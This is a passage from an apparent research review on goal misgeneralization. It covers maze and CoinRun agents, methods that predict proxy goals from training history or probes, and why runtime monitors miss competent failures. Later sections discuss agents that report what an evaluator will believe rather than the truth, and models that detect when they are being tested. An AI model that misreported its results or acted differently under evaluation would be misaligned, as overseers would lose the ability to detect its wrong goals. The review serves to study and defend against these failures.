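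### Consistent errors and inconsistent ones

The planning argument is about agents that pursue the wrong thing consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how often that is how language models fail. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

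Bias is high when the model keeps making the same mistake, and variance is high when it makes a different mistake each time. Incoherence here means the share of the error due to variance.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment with small networks trained to imitate an optimizer, variance eventually accounted for most of the error as the networks grew.

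If the same holds for planners, the failures that remain in a more capable agent doing hard tasks will often look like accidents, and the harm from a consistent wrong goal will be less of a concern. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model makes fewer inconsistent mistakes. If a model's total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while its variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. Bias also doesn't always reflect a wrong goal, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer may just be ignorant. The models tested were from 2025, and current ones can complete much longer tasks.

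### A usable model that the planner can't use

Better predictions make an agent more competent only if it can turn them into good plans. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that predict in a latent space, a compressed representation of the environment. One problem was that the planner judged long plans by their predicted final state but carried out only the first part of each plan before planning again. Scoring the predicted state at the end of that first part fixed the problem on two standard tasks.

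On TwoRoom Far Door, a harder task that involves deceptive navigation, the best planner that used a single score in the latent space succeeded 26.5% of the time. A system that chose waypoints and used a local controller to reach them succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time. Vesessook and Yang conclude that planning can fail even when the learned representation is usable.

The result weakens the link between model quality and competence. An agent with a good model may still fail to reach its wrong goal. It may also become much more dangerous if its developers give it a better way to plan, even if it learns nothing new about its environment.

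### Rejecting false targets and learning the right ones

In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of the environment to stop planners from pursuing unreachable targets. They added an evaluator to existing agents that estimates whether a proposed target can be reached. In one of their test environments, a grid, the agent must find a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. A planner might propose a state that can't exist, such as a grid with no agent in it, or one that can no longer be reached, such as a state without the sword after the agent has picked it up, since the agent can't drop it.

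The evaluator learns $D(s,g)$, the number of steps from state $s$ to target $g$, by watching the agent move:

$$D(s,g)\leftarrow 1+D(s',g),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The distance is 0 if $s'$ is part of the target and infinite if the episode ends there without reaching it. The estimates for unreachable targets therefore grow without limit. (In practice the evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps, so it can also judge whether the agent will arrive in time.) In controlled experiments, adding the evaluator significantly reduced the pursuit of impossible targets and improved performance for several kinds of agent.

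The evaluator checks only whether the agent can reach a target, so it wouldn't reject the blue door, which the robot can reach. It would keep the robot from heading for doors that don't exist, which would make the robot better at delivering to blue ones. With the same check, the keys-and-chests agent might stop chasing the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, but it would still collect every useless key in the maze. Such filters reduce the harm from accidents but could increase the harm from a wrong goal that the agent can reach.

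*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) combines this work with a mechanism that lets a planner attend only to the parts of a state relevant to its current intention. Agents with this mechanism did better on tasks outside their training. But success on new tasks could come from better skills or better goals, and the mechanism will not correct a wrong intention.

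Better knowledge of the environment seems more likely to help earlier, while the agent is still acquiring its goal. Trinh and colleagues argue that their CoinRun result shows why learning nuanced representations is important. Richer features could make the intended goal learnable, but something in training would still have to favor that goal over the proxy.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a way to make training favour the intended goal. An adversary picks the training levels on which the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. If a mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is highest on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. In theory, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case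 regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on any mix of levels it later encounters.

In the maze with cheese in the corner, this kind of training worked when only 1% of the underlying levels separated the two goals, compared with about 10% for ordinary training. When the most flexible adversary was given the exact regret, training worked at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. When that adversary had to estimate regret from experience, training did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because the agent rarely happened to find the best possible reward.

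A good environment model could help such an adversary generate situations that separate one goal from another. More capable systems might also be better adversaries, as the researchers hope. Both ideas require a correct reward in the new situations, and the experiments varied the training levels and methods, not the quality of any environment model. Knowledge of the environment might prevent a wrong goal if it is available during training, but an agent that gains the same knowledge after its goal is fixed can only use it to plan.

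No published experiment appears to have varied the quality of an agent's environment model while holding its proxy goal fixed. Pan and colleagues kept the faulty rewards fixed but changed many aspects of capability at once, while Timor and colleagues varied the errors in learned models but didn't let an agent plan with those models. Researchers could run such an experiment with an agent like PlaNet, because they could improve its transition model without retraining its reward model.

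## Predicting the proxy goal from training history and from internal state

Developers know how they trained an agent even if they never look inside its network. This training history can be very informative about the agent's goal, since placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun levels changed what the agents went for. If the history already predicts the goal, examining the agent's environment model is worth the effort only if it improves the prediction.

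The blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* speculates that training favours whichever successful goal takes the fewest parameters to encode, because more settings of the network's parameters then produce it. A commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more. Nobody in the discussion tested either idea. Brown and Young have since developed a method that resembles the commenter's suggestion and makes numerical predictions.

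### Agents trained on one object, then another

Brown and Young trained 298 agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of -0.1. Some agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and others did the same and then trained on a different object for 3 million more. Some of the training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

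An agent that has only been rewarded for reaching red crosses might pursue red things, crosses or both. To find out which, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been goals, and ran 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

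Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between a blue cross and a red ring, so its choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score $s$ and assuming that

$$p(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. So 24 numbers summarize an agent's choices across 276 pairs quite well. But a network that only steers more strongly towards some visual patterns than others would also choose consistently, so this doesn't show that the network contains a ranking of objects.

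### Strong features and blocked ones

To measure how much an agent valued a feature, Brown and Young averaged its scores over all the objects with that feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest, possibly because the maze walls were black too. But the preference depended on which shape and colour were paired in training. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and valued diamonds only weakly.

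Goals from the first stage of training persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. The second stage had no blue diamonds, so it gave the agent no reason to stop pursuing them.

When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and hardly learned to value the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. An agent that already goes to red things gets nearly all the reward in the second stage, so it has little left to learn from the cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

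*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a related theoretical result for classifiers. It analyses a small network whose correct rule is whether exactly one of two inputs is true, when a simpler feature also correlates with the answer. The simpler feature competes with the correct rule and eventually suppresses it. If the correlation is as strong as it can be, the simpler feature always dominates. Standard CoinRun has a correlation that strong, but the theorem does not cover reinforcement learning or networks as large as those used in CoinRun.

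### Latent policy gradients

The prediction method of Brown and Young, called latent policy gradients, replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, $w$. It describes an object by a list $\phi$, with a 1 for each feature that the object has and a 0 for each that it lacks. The agent's value for the object is

$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw,$$

where $S$ is a matrix, the same for every agent, that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature. If the maze contains objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted chance of reaching $a$ first is $e^{v_a}/(1+e^{v_a}+e^{v_b})$. The 1 stands for reaching neither.

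The method simulates training by adjusting $w$ to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A constant $\tau$ keeps it from becoming perfectly reliable. The adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If there is no distractor and training runs to completion, the result is

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi .$$

The numerator is the goal's target value minus its current value. The formula closes this gap with the smallest possible change to $w$, by projecting $w$ onto the plane where the goal has its target value.

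Take a case with two features, shape and colour, and suppose that the agent comes to value shape more readily, with $S=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. The target value is 4 and $w$ starts at zero. The agent trains on an object with both features, so $\phi=(1,1)$, $S^{\top}\phi=(2,1)$ and $\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2=5$. Then

$$w=\tfrac{4}{5}(2,1)=(1.6,\;0.8),\qquad Sw=(3.2,\;0.8).$$

An object with only the shape has a value of 3.2, and one with only the colour has a value of 0.8. If the agent reaches one of them, it reaches the one with the shape about 92% of the time, because $1/(1+e^{-2.4})\approx0.92$. The reward did not distinguish between the two features, but a twofold difference in $S$ produced a fourfold difference in value.

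Now the agent trains on the object that has only the colour. Here $S^{\top}\phi=(0,1)$, so training can change only the second number in $w$, which rises from 0.8 to 4. The shape's value stays at 3.2. The table compares this agent with others that had different histories.

| Training history | Value of shape | Value of colour | Chance of choosing shape over colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 3.2 | 0.8 | 92% |
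| Both features, then colour only | 3.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Colour only | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| Colour only, then both features | 0 | 4 | 2% |

The second and fourth agents trained on the same two objects in opposite orders. In the fourth agent, colour completely blocks learning about shape, because the object with both features already has its target value when the second stage begins.

Real objects in these mazes always have both a colour and a shape, so the blocking is only partial. Suppose every shape has the same strength of 2, and an agent trains on a red diamond, then on a red cross. When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 0.8 because it is red. Training adds the remaining 3.2, with 2.56 going to the cross and 0.64 to red. The cross ends up below the 3.2 it would have reached without the first stage, red rises to 1.44, and the diamond stays at 3.2.

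Brown and Young fitted $S$ and $\tau$ to their agents' choices. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, which gives a target value of 1.43 and implies that the agent reaches the goal about 81% of the time. In the formula, with their fitted $S$ and a start from zero, shape accounts for 67% of a red cross's value but only 44% of a red diamond's. The formula therefore predicts the reversal between the two agents described above, but it underestimates the second agent's preference for red.

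### How well history predicts

The loss in the next table is the KL divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities, so a perfect prediction scores 0.

| Method | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
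| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The results in the last two columns are the most impressive because they test the method on kinds of training absent from its data. Its loss there was about half that of assigning equal probabilities. Leaving out the first stage made the predictions much worse, so early goals matter a lot. Leaving out only the order made them slightly worse, so the blocking and ordering effects are real but explain little of the variation.

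When fitted to all the agents, the method also identified the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of clear cases. This fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, presumably because more of the remaining cases came from agents that seldom reached either.

These predictions need more than a training record, because Brown and Young fitted 57 constants to the choices that other agents had made in the test mazes. Using the method therefore requires having already observed many similar agents out of distribution, which is easy with small mazes but hard for a company with one expensive robot. The study also covers only one training algorithm, one network design, one kind of maze and at most two stages. Finally, the method assumes that the values of features add up, so it can't represent an agent that pursues red crosses but not other crosses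 or other red things.

Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, a limit that matters more for the question of internal state. They argue that the many symmetrical combinations of colours and shapes serve much the same purpose as repeated runs. Those combinations may be enough to estimate average effects, but they can't show how much two agents with identical training histories would differ.

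### The same training, a different goal

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured that variation by training over 1,000 agents. They began with the maze in which an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

The agent's preference for the gem in the original experiment is weaker evidence that it favours colour over shape than it seemed, because in many mazes the agent couldn't have detected the line. The game shrinks its picture before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear completely in about half of them, while the gem disappeared in only about 20%.

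Ramanauskas and Şimşek used 5 by 5 mazes, pure colours and redrawn objects, which cut the time to train an agent on a graphics processor from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. Many agents chose a green line over the yellow gem, while others chose the gem. Nearly all the agents still navigated the maze well.

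The likely explanation is that the network receives the picture as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line shows up in both of those grids and the network can learn to find it in either. An agent that relies on the red grid can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer colour. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both objects, and many such agents seem to choose the line, which looks like a preference for shape.

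To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly. How strongly an agent preferred green to red explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which is good support for the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. In another experiment, they trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one grid, and expected no disagreement. Those agents also split about evenly, between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know why.

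Among 512 agents trained on a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained and examined a few dozen agents would probably not find one like it.

### What is left for internal state to explain

Brown and Young's results give a rough idea of how much an observer could gain by knowing more about the individual agent. Their method had a loss of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for predicting equal chances. Fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's own choices gave a loss of 0.092, so even perfect knowledge of an agent's scores would have reduced the loss by only about another 0.06. Over half of that gap comes from the method's assumption that feature values add up, which a better method based on history might drop.

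If agents with the same training history but different seeds split evenly between two objects, no method that uses only the history can predict an agent's choice better than a coin toss. The agents must differ internally, so in principle an observer could tell them apart before the test. For the yellow line, researchers might be able to do this by blanking out the red grid in ordinary training mazes and seeing which agents can no longer find the line.

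This would count as predicting a goal from internal state, but hardly from how well the agent models its environment. The agents that preferred red and those that preferred green had apparently learned the same things about walls and routes, but they differed in which visual signal they used to find the target.

The most encouraging evidence for predicting the proxy goal from internal state concerns how easily features can be extracted from a model. Lovering and colleagues found that they could predict how much a feature influences a language model's decisions from how easily a probe can extract it before fine-tuning and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for using it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends this work to fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and finds a bias towards features that are easier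 to extract. According to *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), Lovering and colleagues' result means that the harder the relevant feature is to extract compared with the misleading one, the more data a model needs before it relies on the relevant one.

Extractability plays much the same role as the matrix $S$ in Brown and Young's method, but researchers can measure it before the training that sets the goal. Nobody seems to have tried replacing the fitted $S$ with probe measurements. If that worked, researchers would not need to observe other agents out of distribution first.

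By contrast, the only scored predictor for the maze agent that often ignored cheese used features of the maze, not the network's activations. More broadly, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

### Generating the candidate goals

Concept extrapolation trains several models that all fit the training data and uses unlabelled examples of the new situation to make them differ, rather than predicting which goal one agent has learned. Armstrong and colleagues used it in CoinRun to obtain one reward hypothesis for the coin and another for the right-hand end of the level.

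*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) explains how a later version of the algorithm works for classifiers. Suppose a company has labelled photographs of its old corridors, where the addressed door was always blue, and unlabelled photographs of a new building. It trains two classifiers to recognize the right door, and both learn to label the old photographs correctly. For each new photograph, the algorithm calculates how likely the classifiers are to disagree. If one gives a door a 0.7 chance of being right and the other gives it 0.4, the chance that the first labels it right and the second labels it wrong is $0.7\times0.6=0.42$. The algorithm then selects the photographs with the highest chances of disagreement and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently about them.

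With luck, one classifier learns to recognize blue doors and the other learns to recognize the address on the label. They can still agree about a blue door that is also the right one, because the algorithm doesn't force them to disagree everywhere.

Armstrong and colleagues collected the unlabelled CoinRun images by having the agent move mainly to the right and saving the first 50 steps in each new level. The agent trained on the hypothesis a person had chosen turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

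This result bears on the rival hypothesis that better knowledge of the environment leads to the intended goal. The images contained new information about the environment but none about reward, so a person still had to identify the intended goal.

The algorithm needs an estimate of how often the candidate goals disagree in the new situations, and a bad estimate can spoil the result. Daniels and colleagues tested it on bird pictures whose background usually matches the kind of bird. On the hardest group of pictures, a classifier trained in the ordinary way was right 51.1% of the time. Their algorithm was right 70.9% of the time when they assumed that the candidates disagree on at least half of the new pictures, but only 53.9% when they assumed at least a tenth. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant; for example, one might learn to depend on the carpet in the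 new building.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied two similar methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They found that accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data didn't suit the method. Using the second-best network design or pretraining could lower it by up to 20 points. Generating more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement. They also point out that nobody can choose the right hypothesis afterwards if it wasn't generated.

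Even a complete list of the goals an existing agent might have wouldn't show which one it is pursuing. The list would help an observer decide what to test, since the observer could build situations in which those goals would lead to different actions.

### A direct test of the environment model

*Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (Zahorodnii, 2025) describes a technique that might improve an agent's environment model without changing the training reward or anything that correlates with it.

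Zahorodnii trained a network to predict what would happen next in Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly between pipes. The network received only the distances to nearby obstacles and the latest action. During training, linear probes tried to read true facts about the game from its internal state, such as the bird's height and speed, and their errors counted against the network:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{k,t}\left(W_k r_t-f_{k,t}\right)^2.$$

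Here $r_t$ is the network's internal state at step $t$, $f_{k,t}$ is the true value of fact $k$, and $W_k$ is the probe for that fact. A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the network to store the facts in a readable form. The network's predictions, which are its main task, kept improving as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 64, and the benefit was about as much as that from doubling the network's size.

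Zahorodnii trained the network on recorded play without rewards, so it had no goal that could misgeneralize. A direct test would add the same probe loss to an agent that learns from reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes would suit this test well, because training in them takes little compute and the same training history already leads to different goals.

Every agent would train to reach a yellow line, with the same reward and kinds of maze. Groups of agents would differ only in $\lambda$. The added facts would describe the layout and where each of the four moves would take the agent, so that the probe loss covers the dynamics as well as the current state. After training, researchers would measure each agent's model with fresh probes in new mazes and write down a prediction of its goal before offering it a yellow gem and a green line.

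Comparing groups with different values of $\lambda$ would show whether a better environment model changes the goal. The experiment would also show whether probe scores improve on predictions from training history. The predictor based on history has to include $\lambda$, since $\lambda$ is part of that history. Otherwise the probe scores might seem useful only because they reveal which group an agent came from.

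Suppose that 60 of 100 agents with the same history choose the line. The best prediction from history is a 60% chance for each agent, which gives an average log loss of 0.67. Now suppose that the probe scores divide the agents into two halves, and that 90% of one half and 30% of the other choose the line. Predictions that use the scores would have a loss of 0.47. If the improvement held up on agents not used to fit the predictor, internal state would provide predictive information that history lacks. If the loss stayed at 0.67, those probe scores would not help predict the agents' choices, however accurately they described the maze.

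Several things could make the result misleading:

- **The probe loss may teach the goal.** If the added facts include the target's shape, shape becomes easier to extract, and the agent may come to pursue it for that reason alone. Leaving shape out may not be enough. In Zahorodnii's networks, even facts that were not in the probe loss became easier to read than in an untrained network. Researchers would have to measure the extractability of shape and colour in every group. They could also include a group that deliberately adds shape, just as a CoinRun version could add the coin, which Trinh and colleagues think their agent fails to represent.
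- **The probes may read the wrong thing.** A probe for lines could really be detecting yellow, just as a probe for the addressed flat could learn to find blue doors. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that accurate linear probes often have this fault. Researchers need to check the probes on pictures in which shape and colour vary separately, but the agent must not train on those pictures, since that would break the correlation that the test is supposed to preserve.
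- **The probe loss may change more than knowledge.** An agent that learns faster visits different parts of the maze and so gets different experience. A control group could have a probe loss with meaningless targets, to show how much comes from the extra training signal itself. Training failures are a problem too. In one comparison by Zahorodnii, 30% of the networks with the probe loss completed training without breaking down, compared with 7.5% of those without it. Comparing only the survivors could mistake a difference in which networks survive for an effect of knowledge.
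- **The actor may not use the improved model.** The probe loss should act on layers that feed the actor, and researchers should check by intervention that changing the stored facts changes the agent's route.

Researchers could use the same agents to test whether a better model of the environment makes an agent more competent at pursuing a wrong goal, by measuring how long each agent takes to reach the object it chose. Trained agents already need only about four steps in the 5 by 5 mazes, which leaves little room for improvement, so the test would need larger mazes.

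Researchers would need about 390 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in the share that choose the line. At 40 minutes per agent, that is about 260 hours of GPU time per group. Even from an experiment of that size, they would learn very little about unexpected behavior that occurs in only one agent in 500.

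## Why competent failures are hard to notice

Researchers found most of the wrong goals described so far because they suspected them and built situations to expose them. An overseer who suspects no particular goal has to rely on general checks, most of which test whether an agent has lost its skills.

### What each check would catch

Suppose the company that owns the delivery robot has five checks. The table compares the results each check would give for a robot that circles by the lift in the new building and for one that takes every parcel to a blue door.

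| Check | Robot circling by the lift | Robot delivering to blue doors |
|---|---|---|
| Reward earned in training | No alarm | No alarm |
| Tests in corridors like the training ones | No alarm | No alarm, unless a test happens to separate the two goals |
| Signs of confusion in its actions | Probably an alarm | Probably no alarm |
| Odd inputs | Probably an alarm | Perhaps an alarm, but also on correct deliveries |
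| A probe on its activations | An alarm if the probe tracks progress | An alarm only if the probe can tell the two goals apart |

By definition, the training reward can hardly reveal a proxy goal. More tests of the same kind help only if they include a situation where the proxy and the intended goal require different actions, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a proxy-distinguishing situation. If one corridor in 10,000 is proxy-distinguishing, 1,000 test deliveries have about a 10% chance of including one. Even if they did, the robot would score 99.9%, and an engineer might well blame the single failure on bad luck. Measuring the reward after deployment would work much better, but it requires someone to read the labels.

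Monitors that run while a robot works usually look for problems other than competent failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes one that combines two warning signs, a series of unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty about what to do next. It needs a few successful runs for calibration and no examples of failure. The monitor is suited to detecting when a robot is lost, but a robot approaching a blue door is unlikely to be uncertain, since it did the same thing throughout training. Likewise, the CoinRun agent was no less sure of its actions when the coin had moved, and most of its requests for help came too late.

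*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) tested how well a monitor of uncertainty in a robot's actions detects when the robot competently does the wrong thing. In a simulated scene with ten possible tasks, OpenVLA was given prohibitions, such as not to put the bowl on the stove. It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs and stalled in the other 25. The monitor flagged 21% of the runs in which it did the forbidden task and 19% of those in which it stalled, so an alarm gave almost no information about whether the robot had disobeyed.

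Like the other robot policies trained by imitation, OpenVLA isn't a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Its fine-tuning instructions for these tasks also contained no negations, so it may not have learned how "not" should change its actions, although a probe could easily detect the word in its early layers.

In another experiment, the instruction changed partway through a run. The robot followed the new instruction only 35% of the time. More often it stalled, and in 23 of 285 runs it completed a task other than the one in the new instruction. The next table shows how well several monitors separated the failures from the compliant runs, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen compliant run, so guessing would give 0.5.

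| Monitor | All failures to comply (180 runs) | Wrong task completed (17 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the robot's goal, in its last layer | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Probe on camera images and the instruction | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Probe for whether the robot will succeed | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Uncertainty in the robot's actions | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The two monitors in the lower rows did worse on completed wrong tasks than on failures in general, most of which were stalls. The two in the upper rows, which compare the task the robot seems to be doing with the instruction, did not. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because the robot nearly always complied with some changes of task and never with others. A predictor given only the pair of tasks and the timing of the change scored 0.96 on all failures. Within pairs of tasks, the goal probe still scored 0.88 and action uncertainty 0.59.

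The probe on images and text did about as well as the one that read the robot's activations, without needing access to the network. Both probes needed labelled examples of all ten tasks. The training corridors contain no examples that separate the delivery robot's two possible goals, so a goal probe trained there would not learn to tell them apart either.

Alarms for unfamiliar inputs have a different weakness. Red and green doors might set one off whether or not the robot went to the right flat. The alarm would still be useful if it led somebody to check the labels, but it might not go off at all. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime* looks for unfamiliar observations in the policy's own representation of the scene. If the policy hardly represents a feature, as may be true of the coin in CoinRun, the monitor may not detect a change in it.

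### Asking the agent

The company could also ask the robot whether it delivered the parcel to the right address, and a robot with a good environment model may well have the answer. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al.) uses a general result about goal misgeneralization to prove that training can't guarantee honest reports.

They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which facts influence which others, what the agent can observe when it decides, and what the training objective depends on. A distribution shift changes the probabilities of some of the facts. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of distributions used in training, $U$ the training objective and $\tilde U$ some other objective. Training is ambiguous between the two if they have exactly the same best policies in every training distribution:

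$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb E_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U]=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb E_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal S.$$

Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. The other objective, $\tilde U$, diverges substantially from $U$ if, under some shift, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ is very bad for $U$. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is optimal for $U$ in training but, under new distributions, is optimal for $\tilde U$ and very bad for $U$. This definition is stricter than those of Langosco and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues, which don't require optimal behaviour.

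They prove that if training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, and the training strategy may produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it may produce one that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere, such as a perfect blue-door robot. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for $U$ in every training corridor, so the strategy may produce it. But it does very badly on $U$ in the new building.

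The agent in this proof has a correct model of its environment and a wrong goal. But the lemma's conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that training doesn't favor any agent over another that performs equally well. The lemma also requires training to leave the goal exactly ambiguous, and even one training corridor with a red door at the right address would remove that ambiguity.

The main result applies the lemma to answering questions. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable. The developers want to ask about latent facts, which they can't observe, so their feedback can only reflect an evaluator's best guess. Suppose the evaluator judges each delivery from a photograph of the parcel at a door. In the training corridors, a blue door in the photograph always means a correct delivery, and the evaluator is always right. An honest robot, which reports what it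 believes about the parcel, then earns full reward for its answers. So does an "evaluation simulator", which reports what the evaluator will conclude from the photograph. In the new building, the parcel is at the wrong flat but the door is blue. The honest robot reports the mistake, while the evaluation simulator reports a correct delivery.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between optimal agents may produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator already makes predictable mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator, because agents are rewarded for agreeing with the evaluator.

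An agent with a wrong goal can still answer questions honestly. A robot could pursue blue doors and still report accurately that it had left the parcel at the wrong address, if its training in answering questions had generalized well. The theorem shows only that good answers in training can't guarantee accurate reports later.

The results rest on several assumptions:

- **Shared concepts.** The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them. Friedl and colleagues suggest relaxing this with diagrams in which agents have different models. That would probably make the problem harder, since it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the agent has no matching concept.
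- **Simple questions.** The questions ask for the value of one variable. Extending the results to questions about what causes what seems feasible.
- **A well-informed evaluator.** The evaluator may lack information but has a correct model of the world. Real evaluators don't.
- **Decisions that leave the environment unchanged.** Only some of the results need this, including the one about predictable mistakes, because they rely on Richens and Everitt's theorem. Ceriscioli and Mohan have partly relaxed it.
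- **Indifferent training.** Any optimal agent might come out of training, for all that the developers know.

The last assumption is the most promising one to drop. Real training has biases that might favour honest answers, though the proof gives no reason to think they do. Developers could also base feedback on the agent's internal state, an approach Friedl and colleagues recommend studying. They would then need to read the agent's beliefs, and probes are not yet reliable enough for this under distribution shift.

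### Knowing that a situation is a test

Unlike an evaluation simulator, which needs some model of its evaluator, the blue-door robot needs no information about overseers. Its failure is hard to notice only because a wrong delivery looks like a right one. If the company tested the robot in a building with doors of every colour and read the labels, the robot would fail there as it does in deployment.

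That reasoning may not hold for an agent that has learned to tell when it is being tested. Such an agent could act differently in tests than in deployment, so even a well-chosen test could fail to reveal a wrong goal.

There is a limit to how different its behaviour can be, because an agent can't act on a difference that its internal state doesn't register. Suppose half of a set of situations are tests, and the best possible classifier that reads the agent's whole internal state identifies them with accuracy $a$. For any single decision, the failure rates in deployment and in tests then satisfy

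$$|f_{\text{deployment}}-f_{\text{test}}|\le 2a-1.$$

If $a$ is 0.6, the two rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points. This bound gives little reassurance in practice, because a real probe may be much less accurate than the best possible classifier. A high $a$ doesn't show that the agent behaves differently, since the agent may ignore the difference.

Researchers have tried to measure whether language models distinguish tests from real use. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could classify transcripts as one or the other with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people, according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). Other researchers have used probes to detect the distinction in models' activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares such probes with random directions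 and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of probe and finds a stronger signal in larger models.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) probed six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They found a direction in each model's activations by comparing 16 pairs of prompts stating that the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They then used that direction to separate real users' messages from the questions in an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 and was higher than a random direction's, but at several layers it was below chance.

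A judge model found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers showed awareness. Counting how often a model writes that it might be in a test is therefore a poor measure of what it represents internally.

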